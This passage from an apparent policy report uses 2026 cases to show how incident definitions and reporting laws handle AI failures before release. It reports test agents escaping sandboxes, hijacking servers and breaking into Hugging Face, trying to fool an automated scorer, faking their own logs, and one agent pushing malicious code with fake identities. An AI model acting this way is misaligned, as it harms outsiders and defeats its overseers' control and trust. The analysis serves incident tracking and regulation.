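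A rate also doesn't show which failures mattered. Thirty-one violations might all be the same harmless shortcut, or 30 might be harmless shortcuts and one an agent finding a working route into another company. The AIID could record the unrequested web posts by Claude Mythos Preview because a public account described that episode. Developers could make more such records possible by publishing, next to each rate, a short description of the worst runs, including the date, the model version, what the agent reached and what stopped it.

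## Two 2026 tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents in two cybersecurity tests acted against companies and people who had no part in the tests. OpenAI ran one of the tests, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Both tests measured how well models can hack, so the testers had told the agents to attack other targets.

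### Inside OpenAI, May to early July

OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately, in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble started during training in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. On 26 May some of them reached the internet without permission. Others created files on Hugging Face's site using login tokens that its users had left exposed online. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the unauthorised internet use at about that time.

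On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the internal server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

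By 27 June this was an AI hazard under the OECD's definition. Agents that had found ways onto the internet now controlled a shared server, so the event could plausibly have led to harm outside OpenAI. The behaviour was also likely to recur. OpenAI later found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and had sometimes earned reward for it. If a developer's unexpected losses count as harm, the event was also an incident by the time the server crashed.

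The AI Incident Database (AIID) would probably have counted it as an incident too, as it did when an agent reportedly broke into OpenAI's chip-design server (Incident 1803). But the database requires a public source, and the public did not learn of the events of May and June until August.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's repairs missed some weaknesses, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again. On 9 July one of them took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and agents used it as a base for further attacks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

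Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

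On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no tampering with the site's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its later reconstruction adds that the agents accessed some records of search queries and five customer datasets, which were apparently connected to the test. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

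The clean-up cost counts as harm to property under the OECD's definition, although neither company has published a figure. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that whenever it sent the cloud provider a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation. The agents' restraint probably limited the damage, but it doesn't change the classification.

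Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face thought someone was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about a separate break-in, into OpenAI's own research systems, led its staff to the agents' activity. They connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

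### The classification on each date

The table applies the definitions to what had happened by each date, as if an editor had known all the facts available then.

| Date | What had happened | OECD definition | AIID rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used outsiders' exposed logins to create files | Hazard | Probably an issue, since no source documents any damage |
| 27 June | Agents controlled an internal server, and staff let the test continue | Hazard, or an incident if the developer's unexpected losses count | Probably an incident, with OpenAI as the harmed party |
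| 7 July | Tests resumed after a crash and repairs | The same, and the remaining weaknesses were a hazard in themselves | No new event |
| 9 July | An agent took over an outside customer's application | Incident | Incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Incident | Incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents | Incident, apparently deliberate misuse | Incident, developer unknown |
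| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Incident, from a test | Incident, from a test |

In late June and again in mid-July, the agents got into systems they had no permission to control, gained administrator access and shared what they found with other agents. The system in June belonged to OpenAI, while some of the systems in July belonged to Hugging Face. An editor who counts only harm to outsiders would call the first event a hazard and the second an incident, mainly because of who owned the servers.

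The contrast is not exact, because the agents' activity was not purely internal before July. They had already misused outsiders' logins in May, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking those logins to the later break-in. The July attack was also larger and went further.

Both definitions would have covered the June event in some form, but it went unrecorded because only OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had its own logs and a reason to publish. Even so, its disclosure would have misled a researcher looking for test failures. An editor who read it between 16 and 21 July would reasonably have recorded a criminal attack using a model that was already available.

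The evidence for June is also weaker. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. These were too long to read in full, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, did not cover the earlier training events, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the June alert. The account is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent a warning that it failed to act on.

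The investigation also helps explain why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither definition includes motive, but other developers need to know it, because keeping the answers out of reach would not have been enough to prevent the attack. OpenAI also found a cause in the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

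### What the two records hold

The AI Incident Database covers the whole affair in one record, Incident 1604, which has 12 reports. Its editor inferred the incident date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account, although an agent had taken over the Modal customer's application two days earlier. The editor's timeline starts in early July, so it omits the June alert.

The OECD's monitor (AIM) has at least three entries for the same intrusion, all classed as incidents but for different reasons:

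- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from 21 July, gives disruption of critical infrastructure as the harm. This is doubtful, because what Hugging Face reported was mainly unauthorised access, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from 28 July, treats the security breach itself as the harm.
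- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from 23 August, gives harm to "property and the AI ecosystem". It adds that an investigation by the state of Alabama confirms the harm, but a state can investigate an event that harmed nobody.

The third entry also covers tests by Anthropic and Meta. Anyone adding up AIM's incidents would count the Hugging Face intrusion three times and the other two companies' tests only as part of one entry. AIM's four-day limit on adding articles probably explains some of the repetition.

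The first entry's summary also wrongly says that nobody stole customer data. It later emerged that the agents had copied private files from a customer's account. Little was known when AIM created the entry. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's first statement did not say what data the agents had accessed.

### The AISI test

AISI's test ran from 25 to 28 July. The agents had to break into simulated networks, and the testers deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions identified the networks to attack and several systems that were out of bounds. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the instructions did not tell the agents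 to stay off the internet.

UK AISI found unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused. The institute's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, says that to the best of its knowledge "no real-world harm resulted".

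This arguably still counts as an incident. The OECD's definition sets no minimum amount of harm, and the maintainer was deceived, lost time and was pressured by people who did not exist. Open-source projects also depend on volunteers trusting strangers' contributions, so fake contributors arguably harm a community, which is part of the OECD's fourth type of harm. The AIID lists the test as Incident 1633, and AISI itself is treating it as "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

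These arguments are not very convincing. Maintainers reject bad code all the time, and if an hour of wasted work were enough to make something an incident, every spam message written with AI would be one. AISI's phrase isn't decisive either, because security staff commonly call an attempted break-in an incident whether or not it does damage.

The most serious run is better described as a near miss. The malicious code had reached a real project and needed one maintainer's approval. If approved, it could have spread to anyone who installed the software. The maintainer refused it and worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic, so the refusal was also an external factor under the AIID's near-harm rule.

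AISI had not arranged the project's code review and could not count on it. Reviewing code is a maintainer's job, so the refusal could be seen as an ordinary safeguard rather than a lucky escape. But nobody has measured how often maintainers catch code like this when several apparent strangers vouch for it, so we don't know how near a miss this was.

The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so this run is an incident under the AIID's rules but a hazard under the OECD's, even if both accept the same facts.

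The other 18 actions need not have the same label. Some may have been just failed probes, which the AIID would not normally treat as near harm. An editor who judged each action separately might find one or two near misses and a larger number of issues.

In early August AISI did not yet know whether Mythos 5 had understood that the maintainer was real. The event was a near miss either way, because the code would have been just as dangerous if the agent had believed it was in a simulation. The agent's belief matters more for predicting what the model would do after release. An agent that attacks only what it thinks is fictional might behave better when working for real customers, if it can tell the difference.

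### Lowered safeguards

Both testers had deliberately left out protections that released models have. OpenAI reports that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software the company uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some of the July transcripts and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

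These results are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from released products. They matter less for classifying what happened, because Hugging Face had the same damage to repair whichever safeguards were off. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers if each agent had decided independently, and one can be enough to do damage. Most of the attackers joined an attack that others had started, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

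Developers also routinely switch off these protections to measure the most a model can do. A record that excluded such tests would leave out many of the pre-release failures most likely to reach outsiders.

### Hindsight

The June alert looks much more serious in light of what happened in July. ExploitGym tasks require agents to hack, so responders who traced the suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run had an innocent explanation for it. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts were false alarms. If there were hundreds, letting the run continue may have been reasonable.

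The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and another team had seen agents on the internet without permission in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July crash did not realize the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The people who needed these facts had not put them together. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

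The June event qualified as a hazard because agents with control of a server and a route to the internet could plausibly do damage. Recognizing this did not require foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. But the label alone might have changed little, since OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and still resumed testing two days later.

### How large the gap is

Two cases can show that serious failures go unrecorded until they reach outsiders, but not how often. Both became public because outsiders were involved, so they are a poor sample of failures that stay internal.

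Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which a configuration mistake had connected test agents to the real internet, and nothing else as severe. This suggests that failures on that scale are uncommon at Anthropic. But the scan would have missed a break-in like OpenAI's in June if the agents had stayed on internal systems, because it looked for internet access.

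Less severe failures seem to be more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information about their internal models. The report documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and faked results. This is twice the 22 incidents that the AIID's classifier had labelled as pre-deployment by July, but the two figures measure different things, since many of METR's cases may have harmed nobody. No one outside the companies knows how many runs produced the 44 cases.

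## Reporting laws and events before release

The OECD and the AI Incident Database (AIID) rely on what companies choose to publish, whereas a government can require disclosure. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that make AI developers report certain incidents to a public authority. Such a law could in principle reveal a failure like the one in June 2026 that only OpenAI knew about. But nearly every reporting duty in these laws depends on serious harm, and the EU's duties also depend on whether the system has reached the market.

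### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
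- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's because the OECD worked partly from an earlier draft of it. The European Commission (2025) also aimed to align with the OECD "wherever possible" in its draft guidance on incident reporting. But the EU's threshold is much higher. ROME's cryptocurrency mining can count as harm to property under the OECD's definition, but the lost computing time is unlikely to count as serious harm under the Act. The Act also has no equivalent of the OECD's hazard, so an event that could have caused harm but didn't is not a serious incident.

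Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission originally expected this duty to apply from August 2026. The Act's first major amendment came into force around that time, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). It postponed the main high-risk rules, so Article 73 has little to apply to for now.

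### Tests before a system reaches the market

Even once those rules apply, most training and testing will fall outside them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion holds regardless of the result, so the Act does not cover a laboratory robot that breaks an engineer's arm, although workplace safety law still applies.

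The exception is testing in real-world conditions, which Article 60 allows developers of certain high-risk systems to do before release. They must report any serious incident under Article 73, and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. For example, a company testing recruitment software on real applicants would have to report unlawful discrimination even if it had not yet sold the software.

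An agent that escapes from a sandbox does not fit this exception well. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym agents to stay in the sandbox. A developer that plans a real-world test therefore has to report a serious incident, while one whose test reaches the real world by accident might not have to. The accidental test has the greater need for a reporting duty, since the planned one will usually have better safeguards. A regulator could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer "testing" and so loses the exclusion, but the Act does not address the point.

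Self-driving cars mostly fall under separate rules. The EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules, and California has its own rules for test vehicles.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The agents in the July tests ran on general-purpose models, which the Act treats separately. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable of these, called models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

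Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that it never released. On a strict reading, Article 55 therefore did not require OpenAI to report anything about that model.

Two arguments support a wider reading. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, but only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that copies a stranger's private files plausibly affects that person's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also count a model's life cycle from the start of its main training run, which suggests that a developer who later releases a model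 could have duties covering events before the release. Neither argument clearly settles the case of a model that never goes on sale.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute that the Act applies.

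The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines. OpenAI has signed it in full. According to The Next Web, signatories have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, but the five-day limit gives signatories a reason to report one before anyone has worked out whether the damage was serious.

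Under the Code, a signatory reporting a serious incident should include any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not start a reporting deadline, nor does unexpected behaviour during internal use. The Commission's reporting template of November 2025 follows the Code's list of information to include, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover general-purpose AI models.

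### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law applies even if the model is not on sale. When developers report an incident, they must state whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

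The California State Assembly lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

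A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and, as far as anyone knows, did far less damage than that, so it could qualify only under the fourth kind, the deception clause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that this clause was the only trigger in SB 53 or the AI Act that clearly applied without confirmed harm.

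For the clause to apply, the deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all of these conditions. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task.

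That part of the case has since become stronger. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is a very clear example of deceiving whoever reads it. But on 10 August, before this finding was public, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

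The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, as Arnold and Llerena also thought. SB 53 counts cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and hundreds of agents did both in July. But a break-in at a company that hosts AI models is far less harmful than 50 deaths. Whether the July events meet the condition also depends on what they are compared with. They showed much more risk than OpenAI had assumed when it restarted its tests, but perhaps not much more than an outside expert would already have expected from a model that is good at hacking.

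Whichever comparison is right, the developer has to make it before deciding whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is wrong, because a report is meant to produce the information needed to judge the risk.

### When a test goes beyond its design

The exclusion for elicited behaviour is sensible because testers may provoke bad behaviour on purpose. For example, a tester may tell a model that its monitor is off to see whether it behaves worse. If a developer had to report every case in which it did, the developer could file fewer reports by testing less, and the state would receive many reports of behaviour that the developer had set out to elicit.

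SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym measures hacking, and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement that the incident occur outside such an evaluation arguably met.

A deception test is harder to classify when the agent's behaviour extends to real systems. Suppose testers build a mock monitoring tool to see whether an agent will secretly disable it. The agent does so, then finds the company's real monitoring tool and secretly disables that too. The developer could argue that neither act is reportable because both happened during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, even though the second is the kind of act the state would want to know about.

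The exclusion also gives developers a reason to describe their tests broadly. A developer that called its whole testing programme an evaluation of "deceptive and uncontrolled behaviour" could claim the exclusion for almost anything an agent did during testing.

The AIID's editors faced a similar problem in Incident 1613 and counted the model's unrequested web posts but not the escape that Anthropic had asked for. Legislators could take the same approach by limiting the exclusion to actions against targets that the testers provided, so that it would still cover disabling the mock monitor but not the real one.

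This would require developers to write down in advance which systems a test may touch, as careful testers already do. The boundary would be less clear in a test with live internet access, like the one by the UK's AI Security Institute. Submitting malicious code to a real project clearly went beyond the design, but the testers would have to decide whether an ordinary visit to a website did too.

### Summaries of internal use

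SB 53 provides a second way California might learn about failures before release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

This duty applies even without an incident, so a company could use a summary to describe a contained escape attempt. But the duty depends on the company having made an assessment, and nothing obliges the company to mention particular failures. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, companies have a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all.

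### New York's amended law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Arnold and Llerena, its amended text defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, as does a newer Illinois law, SB 315. New York's definition therefore includes the same deception clause and exclusion for elicited behaviour. The main difference from SB 53 for incidents is that developers will have 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days.

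The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm. It did not require deception. OpenAI's agents took over an internal server in June 2026, which arguably fit both descriptions, so the only real dispute under this version would have been whether the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York later copied California's definition, which made the two states' laws consistent but is less suited to failures in testing.

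### Four test cases under each law

| Case | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Agent uses its developer's computers for its own purpose | No | No, unless the model is on the market and the loss is serious | Only under the deception clause, for example if the agent hid what it was doing |
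| 4. Agent tries to leave its sandbox, which holds | No | No, since nothing outside the sandbox was harmed | Only under the deception clause, and not if the test was designed to elicit deception |
| 5. Agent gets out and an outside company blocks it | No | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach, if the model is on the market | Only under the deception clause |
| 6. Agent gets into a third party's systems | Only in a planned real-world test of a high-risk system, and only if the harm is serious | Probably, if the model is on the market; disputed if it is not | Only under the deception clause, unless the intrusion injures someone or does catastrophic damage |

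In the column for California and New York, failures marked "only under the deception clause" must also materially increase catastrophic risk, so in practice most answers in that column will be no. The AIID would probably record cases 3, 5 and 6 as incidents if there were a public source. The laws, which can compel disclosure, therefore cover fewer failures before release than the AIID, which is a voluntary archive.

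### What has become public

As of early December 2026, no report about the July events filed under any of these laws appears to have been published, and California may not have received any. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

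LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may have no access even to the reports that companies do file with Cal OES. The state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary that combines the incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Herbosch. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews.

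The Commission has confirmed a formal incident report from OpenAI, but it concerns a different event. Outside researchers discovered that in the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki and written about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports that nothing was stolen, that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and that the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The wiki report suggests that a company may report a nearly harmless event when the press is already writing about it, but it is little evidence of whether the company would report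 one that nobody else had noticed.

California learned more by investigating. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that every major AI laboratory had it. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how many of the more than 80 incidents were serious.

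### Triggers that come before harm

In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues assessed the existing rules and proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international attention. An incident can be escalated, which means that countries need to coordinate a response, or it can lead to an alert, or be discarded. Three of the criteria could help with failures before release:

- **Immediate escalation.** Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control all count at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
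- **Pattern detection.** Incidents with the same root cause within a set period are assessed together.
- **Near miss.** A narrowly averted incident leads to an alert if it reveals a weakness that affects other systems or countries.

The first criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a rule is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it causes.

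Pattern detection might have made the most difference at OpenAI, where different teams knew about different events before the July attack. A duty to assess related events together would have given someone the job of connecting them.

The criteria would need changes before a regulator could use them for testing. Gomez and colleagues designed them for problems observed in production use after a model's release, and escalating every escape attempt to foreign governments would be excessive. Their trial of the criteria on ten incidents suggests a milder response. In one incident, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They classified the case as loss of control, but it led only to an alert. An alert would also suit the June takeover of OpenAI's server.

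"Loss of control" is also hard to prove. Arnold and Llerena would let it trigger a report but would not require it for every report. Events would also qualify if they were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security measures. They suggest that less urgent events could go into periodic reports. The June takeover would qualify as a security failure, which OpenAI's engineers could establish from their logs without first deciding whether the agents had meant to deceive anyone or how close the world had come to a catastrophe.

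## Whether a near-miss category could capture these failures

Medicine, aviation and nuclear power all record events that hurt nobody, and each has its own rule for deciding which ones matter. Aviation and nuclear power look at which safeguards failed and which remained. That approach works well for AI agents that escape from tests, but poorly for a robot that learns the wrong thing in a simulator.

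### Near misses in medicine

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts patient safety incidents by how far they got. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) distinguishes four types:

| Type | Meaning | WHO's example |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable circumstance | Significant potential for harm, but no incident | An intensive care unit is badly understaffed for a whole shift |
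| Near miss | The incident did not reach the patient | Staff connect blood to the wrong patient's line but notice before the transfusion starts |
| No-harm incident | The incident reached the patient but did no discernible harm | The patient receives the blood, which happens to be compatible |
| Harmful incident | The incident harmed the patient | The patient receives the wrong blood and dies |

The mistake is the same in the last three rows, but the outcome depends on whether someone noticed in time and whether the blood happened to be compatible. A hospital that recorded only the death would miss most of its chances to learn why its staff mix up blood.

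WHO counts only "unnecessary" harm, so a surgeon's incision is not an incident. The breaking of a gripper that a laboratory expects to break is somewhat similar. WHO also records effects on the hospital, such as bad publicity or extra costs, separately from effects on the patient. An AI record built this way could list a developer's lost computing time without anyone deciding whether that loss makes the event an incident.

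Applying WHO's near-miss category to AI would require deciding who corresponds to the patient. A third party is the obvious choice, although an engineer injured by a robot should count too. WHO counts near misses regardless of who or what stopped them, whereas the AI Incident Database usually requires an external factor to have prevented the harm. WHO also recommends recording how staff "save" a situation, because this can improve training and equipment design.

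### Serious incidents in aviation

International aviation rules define a *serious incident* as an incident whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. According to *ICAO severity classifications for occurrences*, a page by the Dutch air traffic control service LVNL, a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. The British government's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) gives examples such as near collisions and take-offs from a taxiway.

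For a crewed aircraft, the event must happen after someone boards intending to fly and before everyone has got off. This includes test flights but excludes engine tests when nobody plans to take off. An equivalent rule for AI would include tests that interact with real systems and exclude most simulations.

Desjardin's *Identification of serious incidents*, written for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, explains how investigators estimate the probability of an accident in two steps. They first ask whether there is a credible way the event could have become an accident. If so, they look at the defences that remained. These were "effective" if there were several, and "limited" if there were few or none, or if only luck prevented the accident. If the defences were limited, the event is a serious incident.

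Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, add that the only defences that count are those that worked and any still in place behind them. Their number and robustness both matter, and the crew and air traffic controllers are included.

In one of Desjardin's examples, an Airbus A320 approached Paris in 2022 with its air-pressure setting at 1011 instead of 1001, which put it below the correct path. An altitude warning went off. The crew abandoned the approach at low height without seeing the runway, then flew too low again on the second attempt. This time they saw the runway, corrected their path and landed normally. French investigators treated the event as a serious incident.

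This test still depends on judgement. A 2022 working paper submitted to ICAO notes that each country decides for itself what counts as a serious incident, and suggests that countries investigate too few of them.

### Weakened defences in nuclear power

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was a 5 and Chernobyl a 7. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains that many failures of equipment and procedures have no actual consequences. A scale based only on consequences would rate all of these at zero, even though some are much more worrying than others.

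INES therefore has a separate criterion for weakened *defence in depth*, meaning the layers of safeguards around a hazard. When some safeguards fail and others prevent harm, the rating depends on the amount of radioactive material and how badly the safeguards failed. At research reactors and some other sites, raters count the independent layers that remain. Such an event can reach Level 3 at most, and only where a complete failure of the safeguards could cause an accident of Level 5 or above. Raters can add one level if several safeguards failed from a common cause, or if the event exposed poor procedures or safety culture.

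Two of these ideas would be useful for AI. One is to consider how bad things could have become, so that an escape from the same sandbox would rate higher for a skilled hacking agent than for a weak one. This would be hard because experts agree much less about the worst an AI agent could do than about the worst a reactor could do. The other is to count only independent layers, so a sandbox and a monitoring tool that run on the same server would count as one.

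### The six cases

The table applies the three approaches to the test cases, treating third parties as the patients:

| Case | Medicine | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated robot breaks simulated vases | Nothing, or a reportable circumstance if the fault is likely to survive until release | Not a serious incident | Not rated |
| 2. Laboratory robot breaks its gripper | A cost to the organisation only | Not a serious incident, unless a person was within reach | Not rated, because no safeguard failed |
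| 3. Agent uses its developer's computers for its own purpose | Near miss, if it could have harmed outsiders | Depends on the defences between the agent and outsiders | Rated if the agent got past access controls or monitoring |
| 4. Agent tries to leave its sandbox, which holds | Near miss, if there was anyone outside to harm | Incident if other defences stood behind the sandbox; serious incident if few or none did | Probably zero, because the safeguard worked |
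| 5. Agent gets out and an outside company blocks it | Near miss, or no-harm incident if the agent got in first | Serious incident, unless several defences remained | Rated, because the sandbox failed |
| 6. Agent gets into a third party's systems | No-harm or harmful incident | Accident, or serious incident if it did little damage | Rated by the damage or by the failed safeguards, whichever gives the higher level |

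A definition based on actual harm cannot distinguish case 4 from case 5, because neither caused harm. If plausible harm is enough, both may count, but the record still doesn't show which was worse. Counting barriers distinguishes them. Suppose a developer surrounds a test with three independent barriers: a sandbox, a monitor that can stop the run, and a firewall.

| What happens | Harm | Developer's barriers lost | Developer's barriers left |
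|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox holds (case 4) | None | 0 | 3 |
| The agent leaves the sandbox, and the monitor stops it | None | 1 | 2 |
| The agent gets past all three, and an outside company blocks it (case 5) | None | 3 | 0 |
| The agent gets past all three and into the company's systems (case 6) | Some | 3 | 0 |

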